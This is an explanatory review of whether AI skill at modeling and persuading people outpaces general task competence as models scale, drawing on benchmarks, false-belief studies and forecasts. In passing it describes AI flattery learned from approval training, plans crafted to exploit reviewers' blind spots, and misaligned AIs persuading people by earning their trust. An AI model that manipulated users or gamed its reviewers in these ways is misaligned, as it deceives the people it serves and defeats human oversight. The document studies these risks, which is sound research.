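# Does Skill at Modeling Human Minds Outpace General Task Competence as AI Models Scale?

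## What is being compared, and what "outpace" could mean

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. The models show some skill with people. They can often tell from a message that its writer is upset, follow a story in which a character is mistaken about the facts, and talk a voter partway out of an opinion. They have also improved quickly at mathematics, programming and long office tasks. Whether their skill with people improves faster than these other abilities matters to the companies and institutes that test models for danger. If a model could become an expert manipulator while still mediocre at most other work, testers would have to check for manipulation early. If all its abilities rise together, a general measure of progress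 might give them enough warning.

### Modeling a mind and influencing one

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and emotions to others and to predict their behavior from them. If a man leaves his keys in a drawer and his wife moves them to a coat pocket while he is out, anyone with a theory of mind expects him to look in the drawer first. Psychologists call a story of this kind a false-belief test. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) traces the idea to 1970s debates in philosophy and the study of animal behavior, and gives it two parts, making sense of observable behavior and reasoning about unobservable mental states to do so.

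Social inference is the wider skill of understanding interactions between people, such as recognizing that "nice haircut", said after a long pause, was not a compliment. User modeling means inferring a particular person's traits, knowledge, mood or likely choices from what they write or do. For example, someone who asks a chatbot what a loop is has probably just started programming. "Mind-modeling skill" covers all three.

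Social influence is changing what people believe or do. Persuasion is the form that researchers measure most. For example, a chatbot gives supporters of a higher minimum wage reasons to oppose it, and researchers then compare their opinions with those of a control group. The average difference, in percentage points, is the persuasive effect. Some experiments add personalization, giving the model information about the person so that it can tailor its case. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. A shopping assistant that invents a ten-minute deadline manipulates the buyer, even if the product is good. Researchers distinguish a model's efficacy at manipulation, which is how well its attempts work, from its propensity, which is how often it makes them.

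Influence and mind-modeling can each occur without the other, even though we might expect someone who reads people well to persuade them well. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed some participants a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds in favor of in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, and had others discuss the question with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points over a placebo, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The video was the same for every viewer and could not model whoever was watching, yet it had two thirds of the chatbots' effect, though its makers may have had a typical viewer in mind. The chatbots may have drawn on what participants typed (a median of 68 words) or may just have supplied more arguments, and the size of the effect does not show which.

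A system can also predict people without influencing them. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe Maia, a chess program that learned from human games. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts a human player's choice about half the time. It does not persuade anyone, and it has no explicit representation of the opponent's beliefs or plans.

Maia also shows why scores on social tests need careful interpretation. A person who opens a door for a colleague may have reasoned about what the colleague wants or may be acting out of habit, and an onlooker can't tell which. Tests of language models likewise measure only behavior. That is often enough to judge danger, since a manipulator can use a model that predicts people accurately, however it does so. The mechanism matters in unfamiliar situations, where a learned pattern may fail but reasoning about beliefs would still work.

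### Scale, training and uneven profiles

Scale is the size of a model or the computation used to train it, and a tenfold increase is one order of magnitude. Strictly, "as models scale" asks what happens when a developer trains the same kind of model with ten times the computation and changes nothing else. Commercial releases seldom allow this comparison because they also differ in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which shapes how it answers and acts. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering, using reinforcement learning to reward successful outputs. That method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains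 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. A rise in scores from one release to the next therefore combines the effect of scale with the effects of everything else the developer changed, so progress per year is a different rate from progress per tenfold increase in computation.

Models also have jagged capability profiles, meaning that one model can be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the term to a study co-authored by the management scholar Ethan Mollick. It gives the example of an AI shopkeeper at Anthropic that made up a payment address and sold metal cubes at a loss.

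At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this unevenness. They take a model's score *x* on a task, subtract the human average *μ*, and divide by the human standard deviation *σ*:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

They also cap extreme values, for example at 3 standard deviations in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not outweigh the rest. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 below. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, respectively. Their "jaggedness index", which summarizes the spread between the two skills, fell from 1.50 to 0.91.

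### Four meanings of "outpace"

Between those two Gemini models, visual reasoning outpaced mathematics in gain, rising 1.49 standard deviations against 0.30, but not in level, because both models stood higher against people in mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer this example only to illustrate their method, and the mathematics figure could not have passed 2.5 because the maximum AIME score is 15. The gains are also per model generation, not per tenfold increase in computation. A claim that social skill outpaces general competence may rest on either level or gain, and the two can point in opposite directions.

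"Outpace" could also mean that one skill reaches a dangerous level before another. Developers try to identify the point at which a skill could cause severe harm, and Google DeepMind calls its version of this threshold a Critical Capability Level. Or it could mean that a model's social scores rise more than its general ability predicts. Researchers can estimate the expected rise from general ability, which is often summarized as a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks.

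An invented case shows how far the four can diverge. The scores are in human standard deviations.

| Skill | At the start | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | Harmful threshold | Gain expected per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Coding | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Persuasion has the higher level throughout, but coding gains more than three times as much with each tenfold increase in computation. Persuasion becomes dangerous first, at about 46 times the starting computation, while coding needs about 316 times. Persuasion also gains more than expected, while coding gains less. So persuasion outpaces coding on level, threshold and surprise, but not on gain. These verdicts can change. Past roughly 140 times the starting computation, coding has the higher level as well as the larger gain. And if the analysts had set the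 harmful threshold for persuasion at 2.5 instead of 1.5, coding would have become dangerous first, with no change in the models or tests.

The threshold meaning is the most relevant to the order of safety tests, but also the hardest to establish, because someone has to decide how much persuasion is too much. Most published evidence concerns level and gain.

### Why percentages cannot settle it

Comparing gains also depends on the choice of unit. Suppose one skill rises from 60% to 90% on its test and another from 90% to 97%. In percentage points, the first gain is more than four times as large (30 points against 7), but the second skill had only 10 points left to gain, and the last few questions on a test are often the hardest.

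Log-odds allow for this. If *p* is the share of correct answers, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. At 60% the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds 0.41. At 90% they are 9 and 2.20, and at 97% about 32 and 3.48. The rise from 60% to 90% is therefore a gain of about 1.8 in log-odds, and the rise from 90% to 97% a gain of about 1.3, so the two are much closer than they are in percentage points. Log-odds can also reverse the order of two gains. A rise from 60% to 80% is larger than the rise from 90% to 97% in percentage points (20 against 7) but smaller in log-odds (about 1.0 against 1.3).

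Log-odds are a better scale than percentages for success rates, but they are imperfect. They stretch differences near 0% and 100% so much that going from 1% to 2% counts as an increase of 0.7. They also don't correct for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, or for errors in the answer key that keep even a perfect model below 100%.

A persuasive effect is a shift in opinion, not a share of correct answers, so it does not fit the scale. The largest possible shift depends on how many participants were open to changing their minds. A five-point gain in persuasion therefore can't be compared directly with a ten-point gain on a coding test to see which is the bigger advance. Comparing them requires a common reference, such as a human baseline or a measure of the model's general ability.

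### How fast general competence has grown

The best-known measure of general competence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff pay skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and record how long they take. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the AI runs. A model's chance of success can still differ widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

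Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes and the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours late that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week,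 and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate fits the rise from 50 minutes to 40 hours, which is five and a half doublings in about twenty months.

The doubling time of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Time horizons, like percentages, also don't measure difficulty on an even scale. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from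 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Scores have also risen quickly on benchmarks outside METR's suite. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives agents 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the figure was 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1% according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The table compares the rise to 15.8% with three rises from Chen and colleagues.

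| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 54%, June 2024 | 93%, December 2025 | 39 | 2.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 32%, June 2024 | 65%, December 2025 | 33 | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (advanced mathematics) | 1%, June 2024 | 41%, December 2025 | 40 | 4.2 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, July 2026 | 13 | 2.0 |

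The Remote Labor Index shows by far the smallest gain in percentage points, but in log-odds it gained more than software repair did, and in nine months instead of eighteen. The three older benchmarks rose by similar numbers of percentage points, yet the log-odds gain in mathematics is three times the gain in software repair. A social skill could therefore outpace software repair and lag behind mathematics over the same period, so any claim about "general competence" depends on which tasks are used to measure it. Task length is also not a reliable measure of difficulty outside METR's domains. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects did not fall as the time a human needed rose. Agents that finished hours' worth of digital art in minutes failed to transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly.

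Overall progress has probably sped up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Most of the evidence METR found most informative remains redacted.

Measured performance is lower on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes jobs from the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that on these jobs, agents passed 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from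 benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee.

Models are particularly weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Here too, performance is weak but improving. METR rated the best models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and now rates those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

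## Reasons to expect social skill early, and reasons to expect it late

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that he expected AI to surpass humans at persuasion long before it did so in general intelligence. He gave no reasons or date in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. Others had already worked out reasons to expect social skill early, and reasons to doubt that it would come early, when there was little to measure.

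### Learning about writers by predicting text

The most basic reason to expect social skill early is that language models learn by predicting text written by people, whose beliefs and aims affect their choice of words. A model will therefore predict the next word better if it infers what kind of person is writing. If so, a model should learn to model minds from ordinary text, even though nobody sets out to teach it that skill.

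Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article had a single author and consisted of ten statements that the author believed. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles, without any information about who wrote them. The best possible prediction weighs up the three types of author:

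*P*(next statement | statements so far) = Σ *P*(author type | statements so far) × *P*(next statement | author type)

The network seems to have learned to do this. A simple classifier that read its internal state at the fifth statement identified the author's type 98% of the time. That is the best possible accuracy if the two sets of beliefs are equally large and don't overlap. Even a perfect reasoner would misidentify authors who believe everything but whose first five statements all come from one set. This happens with 1 in 16 authors who believe everything, or 1 in 48 (about 2%) of all authors.

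Results from real text are messier but point in the same direction. Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. It never saw the star ratings, yet a single unit predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Forcing that unit to its highest or lowest value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and colleagues asked language models questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. With a neutral prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful, and large models did worse than small ones, perhaps because they had learned the popular misconceptions more thoroughly. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the figure to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%.

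The pseudonymous writer janus concluded more broadly that we should think of a text predictor as a simulator, which can play many characters without being any of them. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* retells a story about a user who got a dumb answer from such a model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a smart one. This makes social test results harder to interpret, since a model may be playing a character less perceptive or persuasive than the best one it could play.

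This explains how social skill could arise untaught, but not why it should come early, since knowledge of physics likewise helps a model predict a physics textbook. To conclude that models learn about people first, we must also assume that clues about the writer help on almost every page, while physics helps on few. That is plausible, but it applies best to simple clues. A reviewer's anger is easier to learn to detect than what one character thinks another believes. Andreas is cautious too, noting that the experiments found only "narrow slices" of beliefs and desires, and that networks often settle on the wrong hidden causes when they have to discover them without labels.

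The argument also applies only to modeling people, not to influencing them. Most documents don't record how their readers reacted, so a model can learn a great deal about writers without learning what changes a reader's mind.

### Training on approval

During post-training, developers use human approval as a reward. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People prefer correct answers, but they also like confident, friendly answers that agree with them. A model that learns from their preferences should therefore get better at pleasing and convincing people, even if its developer only wanted it to be right. Barnes (2021) expected that naive customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions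 (*Risks from AI persuasion*).

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Thoughts on Human Models* why knowledge of people makes a system harder to check. Suppose human reviewers check an AI's plans for a transit system. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a plan that looks good probably is good. But if it also knows what reviewers like, a plan may look good because it exploits their blind spots.

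An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of an AI's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. Then 69% of approved plans are good. If the AI learns to make its bad plans look better, so that reviewers approve 60% of them, that share falls to 27%, even though the plans are no worse.

Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that a small change or a bug could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. Such a system could infer which mistakes we are likely to make and which loopholes we would overlook. They wanted more research on AI that doesn't model people at all, and suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. Developers of language models instead trained their systems on human text.

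However, pleasing people is a different skill from changing their minds. A chatbot that agrees with every user may earn good ratings without persuading anyone of anything new. Approval training is therefore a good reason to expect skill at flattery early, but a weaker reason to expect skill at persuasion.

### Forecasts of early persuasion

Persuasion also needs no equipment beyond a computer, whereas a model that designs a pathogen depends on a laboratory to make it. For that reason, models could cause harm through persuasion earlier than through biology or robotics, but not earlier than through hacking, which also needs only a computer.

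In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that persuasion doesn't require human-level general intelligence, and that language models were advancing faster than the rest of AI. Some persuasive strategies work only after a lot of trial and error on a particular type of person. No human has the time or data for that, but a system that learns from millions of conversations might. Kokotajlo also imagined "coaches" that would advise a human persuader, which could be useful even if they were poor at conversation. Still, he expected progress to be gradual, and gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools would prove a more important problem than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

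Barnes, who later founded METR, set out the case in more detail. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, so a model doesn't have to plan far ahead. It can start by imitating skilled human persuaders, who probably rely less on careful argument than on standard tactics, rhetoric and a show of empathy, which suit language models. Feedback is easy to buy, since at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute chats. If AI takes much longer to learn long-term planning than persuasion, AI persuasion could significantly influence society several years before general intelligence arrives.

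Barnes then estimated the chance that persuasive AI would be technically possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods:

- **15% for "highly competent persuasion".** Half of the people who talk to the AI, knowing that it may be lying, come to trust it above other sources for at least the next few days.
- **30% for a companion.** After some months, half of the people who have one feel an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
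- **30% for an assistant.** Half of its users turn to it for advice ahead of their friends, and let it filter the information they receive.

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". Still, despite having made a detailed case for early persuasion, Barnes thought each version more likely than not to miss the deadline.

There may also be little time left for persuasive AI to arrive first. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling at its current rate, it will grow from a working week to three months of work (about 500 hours) in a little over a year, so persuasive AI would have to be possible about now to arrive a year ahead of that. But Barnes had in mind an AI that could do most of a chief executive's job, which is harder than completing long software tasks half the time, so there may be more time than this.

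Altman's emphasis has shifted since 2023. In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he worried that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, it could subtly convince people of something by accident. This would depend more on enormous reach than on superhuman skill. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. In August 2026, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman named loss of human control and concentration of power as his two main worries. He also admitted that he had underestimated human inertia, though he was referring to working habits, not opinions.

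Testing his forecast requires a definition of superhuman persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, proposes that the AI must be clearly better than the best humans in several important respects, for example a much better politician than Bill Clinton and a much better diplomat than Zhou Enlai. By that standard, current AI is still within the human range. Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, thinks AI could exceed that range soon, but now thinks it is somewhat less likely to do so before it can do AI research on its own. This change followed METR's report on accelerating progress at Anthropic, so it seems to reflect faster general progress rather than slower progress in persuasion.

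### Why mathematics and code might come first

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a computer can score each attempt. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers a reason it works even when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. If the problems vary in difficulty, the easier ones become learnable first, and progress on those makes harder ones learnable.

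Success with people is slower and harder to score than success in mathematics or code. If skills grow fastest where scoring is quick and reliable, models should improve faster at mathematics and code than at social skill. Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI* calls this pattern "verification asymmetry".

Barnes, on the other hand, thought that feedback on persuasion was easy to get. Both could be partly right. Suppose one way of arguing shifts opinions by 2 points more than another on a 100-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,450 people for each version. At Barnes's prices, one comparison would cost about $16,000, while running a program to see whether it works costs almost nothing. Training averages over many noisy scores, so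 it doesn't have to settle every comparison, but the noise means it needs far more conversations. Simulated people would be cheaper, but they would help only if they responded as real people do.

The score may also measure the wrong thing. Barnes points out that what people say just after a conversation isn't always what they believe, and that the effect may not last. A model that learns from such answers could learn only to win polite agreement. Evaluations have the same problem. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that we understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

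All of this applies less to mind-modeling. A false-belief question has a definite answer, which a computer can grade. Developers can also check a model's prediction of a user's next action against what the user does. A shortage of reliable rewards is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in persuasion than in mind-modeling.

### Practiced humans and stubborn opinions

Most people spend their lives working out what others think, but few study graduate-level chemistry. A model might therefore beat the average person at chemistry long before it matches that person socially. The standardized score that Morris and colleagues use can illustrate how large the difference could be. Suppose people average 95% on a social test, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 30% on a chemistry test, with a standard deviation of 15. A model that scores 89% on the social test and 60% on the chemistry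 test would be 2 standard deviations below the human average on the first and 2 above it on the second.

But a high human bar affects only the level of social skill, not how fast it grows. It also matters less for persuasion than for reasoning about beliefs, because most people have little practice at changing strangers' minds about politics.

Practice also helps listeners resist persuasion, which may limit how far even a brilliant persuader can move them. Barnes notes that our ancestors probably faced strong selection both for manipulating others and for resisting manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left. Evidence on human persuasion fits this. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. Political canvassing has small effects, if any, and the measurable effects of propaganda that Barnes found were also small, for example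 one or two percentage points of vote share.

Even if persuasion has a low upper limit, models could still become skilled at it early. If the best possible persuader can shift opinion by only a few points, a fairly weak model might manage the same, and stronger models would then add little.

The limit on persuasion may also be higher than past evidence suggests. Many of the propaganda effects came from only minutes of television a week, and human persuaders rarely have time for long personal conversations. Barnes thinks a charismatic spouse may be the better comparison. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested raised support for in-state tuition by 20 points in one discussion, although opinions reported immediately afterwards may not last.

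*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could persuade people by earning their trust, rather than through the salesman's pitch that persuasion usually brings to mind. If an AI is nearly always right, it will be in people's interest to trust it, and they may not notice when something it tells them is wrong. Being good at resisting strangers gives them little protection against an adviser they trust. But an AI has to be broadly competent to earn that trust, so this kind of persuasion would develop alongside general ability rather than ahead of it.

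### One general ability, and what each view predicts

It is also possible that social skill and general competence are largely the same thing. A model uses the same network for both and learned them mostly from the same text. Following a story about a character with a false belief takes memory, attention to detail and inference, and so does finding a bug in a program. Anything that improves the model should then improve both.

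How far this holds depends on how much training on problems that a computer can grade improves performance on other tasks, a question Toner raises about reasoning models in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. If the improvement is large, practice at mathematics also makes a model better with people, and the shortage of reliable social rewards matters little. If it is small, models will improve faster at mathematics and code than at social skill.

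Even if one general ability underlies every skill, the dangers may not all arrive at once, because harmful persuasion may take more or less of that ability than harmful hacking. Each view could also be right about different skills. Training on text prediction is a good reason to expect models to infer things about writers early, but noisy rewards and stubborn listeners are good reasons to expect persuasion to improve slowly. The views' predictions differ most clearly for four kinds of evidence.

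| Evidence | If social skill comes early | If social skill comes late | If both are one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tests | Models match people here while still weak at mathematics and coding | Models pass people in mathematics and coding first | Scores rise and fall with general scores |
| User inference | Strong after text prediction alone | Weak until developers train on feedback from real users | Improves even when training covers only mathematics and code |
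| Persuasion | Rivals the best humans while general ability is mediocre | Grows slowly, or levels off as models get larger | Grows with general ability, up to any limit that listeners set |
| Safety tests | Models reach harmful manipulation before other thresholds | Models reach thresholds for skills such as hacking first | General scores give warning, and the order depends on where the thresholds lie |

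## Written tests of belief reasoning as models grow

False-belief stories provide some of the clearest evidence on whether mind-modeling improves with scale, because researchers have tested dozens of models with publicly known sizes on the same stories.

### One story and its controls

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested models on twelve similar stories written by an earlier team. In one, Ed puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana moves the keys to the study while he is in the bathroom, so Ed will think they are still in the hall. In the matching true-belief story, Ed watches Seana move the keys, so he will think they are in the study. They ended the story with an unfinished sentence, "Ed thinks the keys are in the", and checked whether a model gave "hall" or "study" the higher probability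 as the next word.

The true-belief story is needed because a model could get every false-belief story right by always naming the place where the object started, without considering what Ed saw. That model would get every true-belief story wrong, so its average would be 50%, no better than guessing.

Researchers need a second, non-social control before they can call a rise in scores a rise in social skill, because a larger model may score higher just by reading better. They can ask a question about the same story that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, such as where the keys were at the start. An even closer match would be to ask where the keys are in a photograph of the hall taken before Seana moved them. To answer, a model must keep an outdated record apart from the present facts, as it must for Ed, but it doesn't have to think about a mind.

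### Early success, rewordings and reasoning models

The psychologist Michal Kosinski made the best-known early claim of success, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). Each of his 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with true-belief controls and reversed versions, and a model had to get all eight stories right to solve the task. GPT-3.5-era models solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged on its own as models learned to predict text.

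Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, had already shown in 2023 that an earlier GPT model failed such stories after small changes that would not confuse a person. Ullman's examples are public, so newer models may have learned the answers. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore uses new stories written on the same principles. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Anthropic's Claude, with its reasoning mode off, answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it changed its answer, noting that Jake had packed the box himself.

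Reasoning models handle such changes better. Across 14 of these questions, Claude earned 10 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. An answer earned half a point if it was nearly right or if the model corrected itself. But every model, including GPT-5, failed on one kind of change. In one such question, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view when Adu returns, so he should see at once where it is. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think people find the question easy because they picture the scene, which is harder to do from text alone.

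They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already sometimes reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social ability. The shoe box example fits this view, since Claude found the right answer when given a second chance. If they are right, early failures on reworded stories showed that models had the ability but used it unreliably. But 14 questions are too few to settle the matter.

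Reasoning can also shift a model's errors from one type of story to the other. De Haan and colleagues reproduce other researchers' results for OpenAI's o3-mini on a reworded version of an older false-belief benchmark. This small reasoning model can spend more or less effort before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
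| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

Extra reasoning brought the model's false-belief score close to perfect but left its average unchanged, because the model had become more inclined to assume that characters were mistaken. Extra reasoning doesn't always have this effect. With more effort, OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true-belief questions and stayed above 95% on false-belief ones.

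One of De Haan and colleagues' tests asked about characters' mental states and, as a small non-social control, about plain facts in the same stories. The models made slightly more than twice as many errors on the mental-state questions, but these errors were on the same few questions, which may just have been hard.

### What size changes

To isolate the effect of size, the controlled studies use models with published weights. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 of them, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used 16 versions of each of the twelve stories, 192 in all. The versions varied what Ed sees, whether the last sentence says that he "thinks" the keys are somewhere or "goes to get" them, and the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model can't do well by always naming the first or last place mentioned. The researchers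 also searched the OLMo models' public training data and did not find the stories there.

Each additional billion parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05, with a 95% credible interval from 0.04 to 0.07. An extra 25 billion parameters would therefore add 25 × 0.05 = 1.25. A model that starts at 50% has log-odds of 0, so its new success rate would be:

*p* = *e*^1.25 / (1 + *e*^1.25) ≈ 3.49 / 4.49 ≈ 78%

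The ends of the interval give 73% and 85%. The same increase would take a model from 90% to 97%.

This estimate shouldn't be applied far beyond the models it is based on. It assumes that each additional billion parameters has the same effect, so growth from 1 billion to 10 billion adds only 0.45, while growth from 10 billion to 100 billion adds 4.5, enough to take a model from 50% to 99%. It also leaves out the type of story, which matters a great deal because larger models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. The pattern is easiest to see in OLMo 2, a family of models from one developer, measured before post-training. The last column is the average of the other four.

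| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% | 57% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% | 73% |

The 13-billion-parameter model scores very well on false-belief stories that use the word "thinks", but it also names the original location in 81% of the true-belief stories that use the word, where that answer is wrong. Its answers depend more on the word "thinks" than on what the character saw.

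Even so, the larger models' answers depend more on what Ed saw. One measure is how much more often a model names the original location when Ed missed the move than when he watched it. In stories with "goes to get", that difference is 2 percentage points for the smallest model, then 4, 44 and 58 for the larger ones. With "thinks", it is 4, 25, 13 and 33. Larger models' answers therefore become somewhat more sensitive to what a character knows, but they also lean more toward treating the character as wrong. False-belief scores alone combine these two effects, so they exaggerate the gain in sensitivity.

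The bias probably comes from ordinary usage. If we know the keys are in the hall, we usually say Ed "knows" they are there. We tend to say he "thinks" so when we are unsure or believe he is wrong. A model trained on such text could learn to link "thinks" with error.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this link in the post-trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They compared the model's internal activity on pairs of stories that differed only in whether they used "thinks" or "goes to get", and treated the average difference as a direction inside the network. They added this direction to the model's activity while it processed other stories. In stories with "goes to get", accuracy rose when Ed had a false belief and fell when he had a true one, much as if the story had said "thinks". Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, so the word "thinks" helps cause the pattern.

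Post-training had mixed effects. Training to follow instructions raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.33, and training to reason raised them by 0.74. But the reasoning models were even more sensitive to the choice of verb. When false-belief stories used "goes to get", they did worse than models without post-training. The test may be unfair to them, since it scores the word that comes straight after the story and leaves them no room to reason first.

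The study's only non-social comparison was a grammar test, which OLMo 2 took at different points in its training. The model scored above 80% on grammar long before it beat chance on false-belief stories, so belief reasoning does not appear as soon as a model has learned the language. But grammar is too different from following a story to show whether the later gains were specific to social reasoning.

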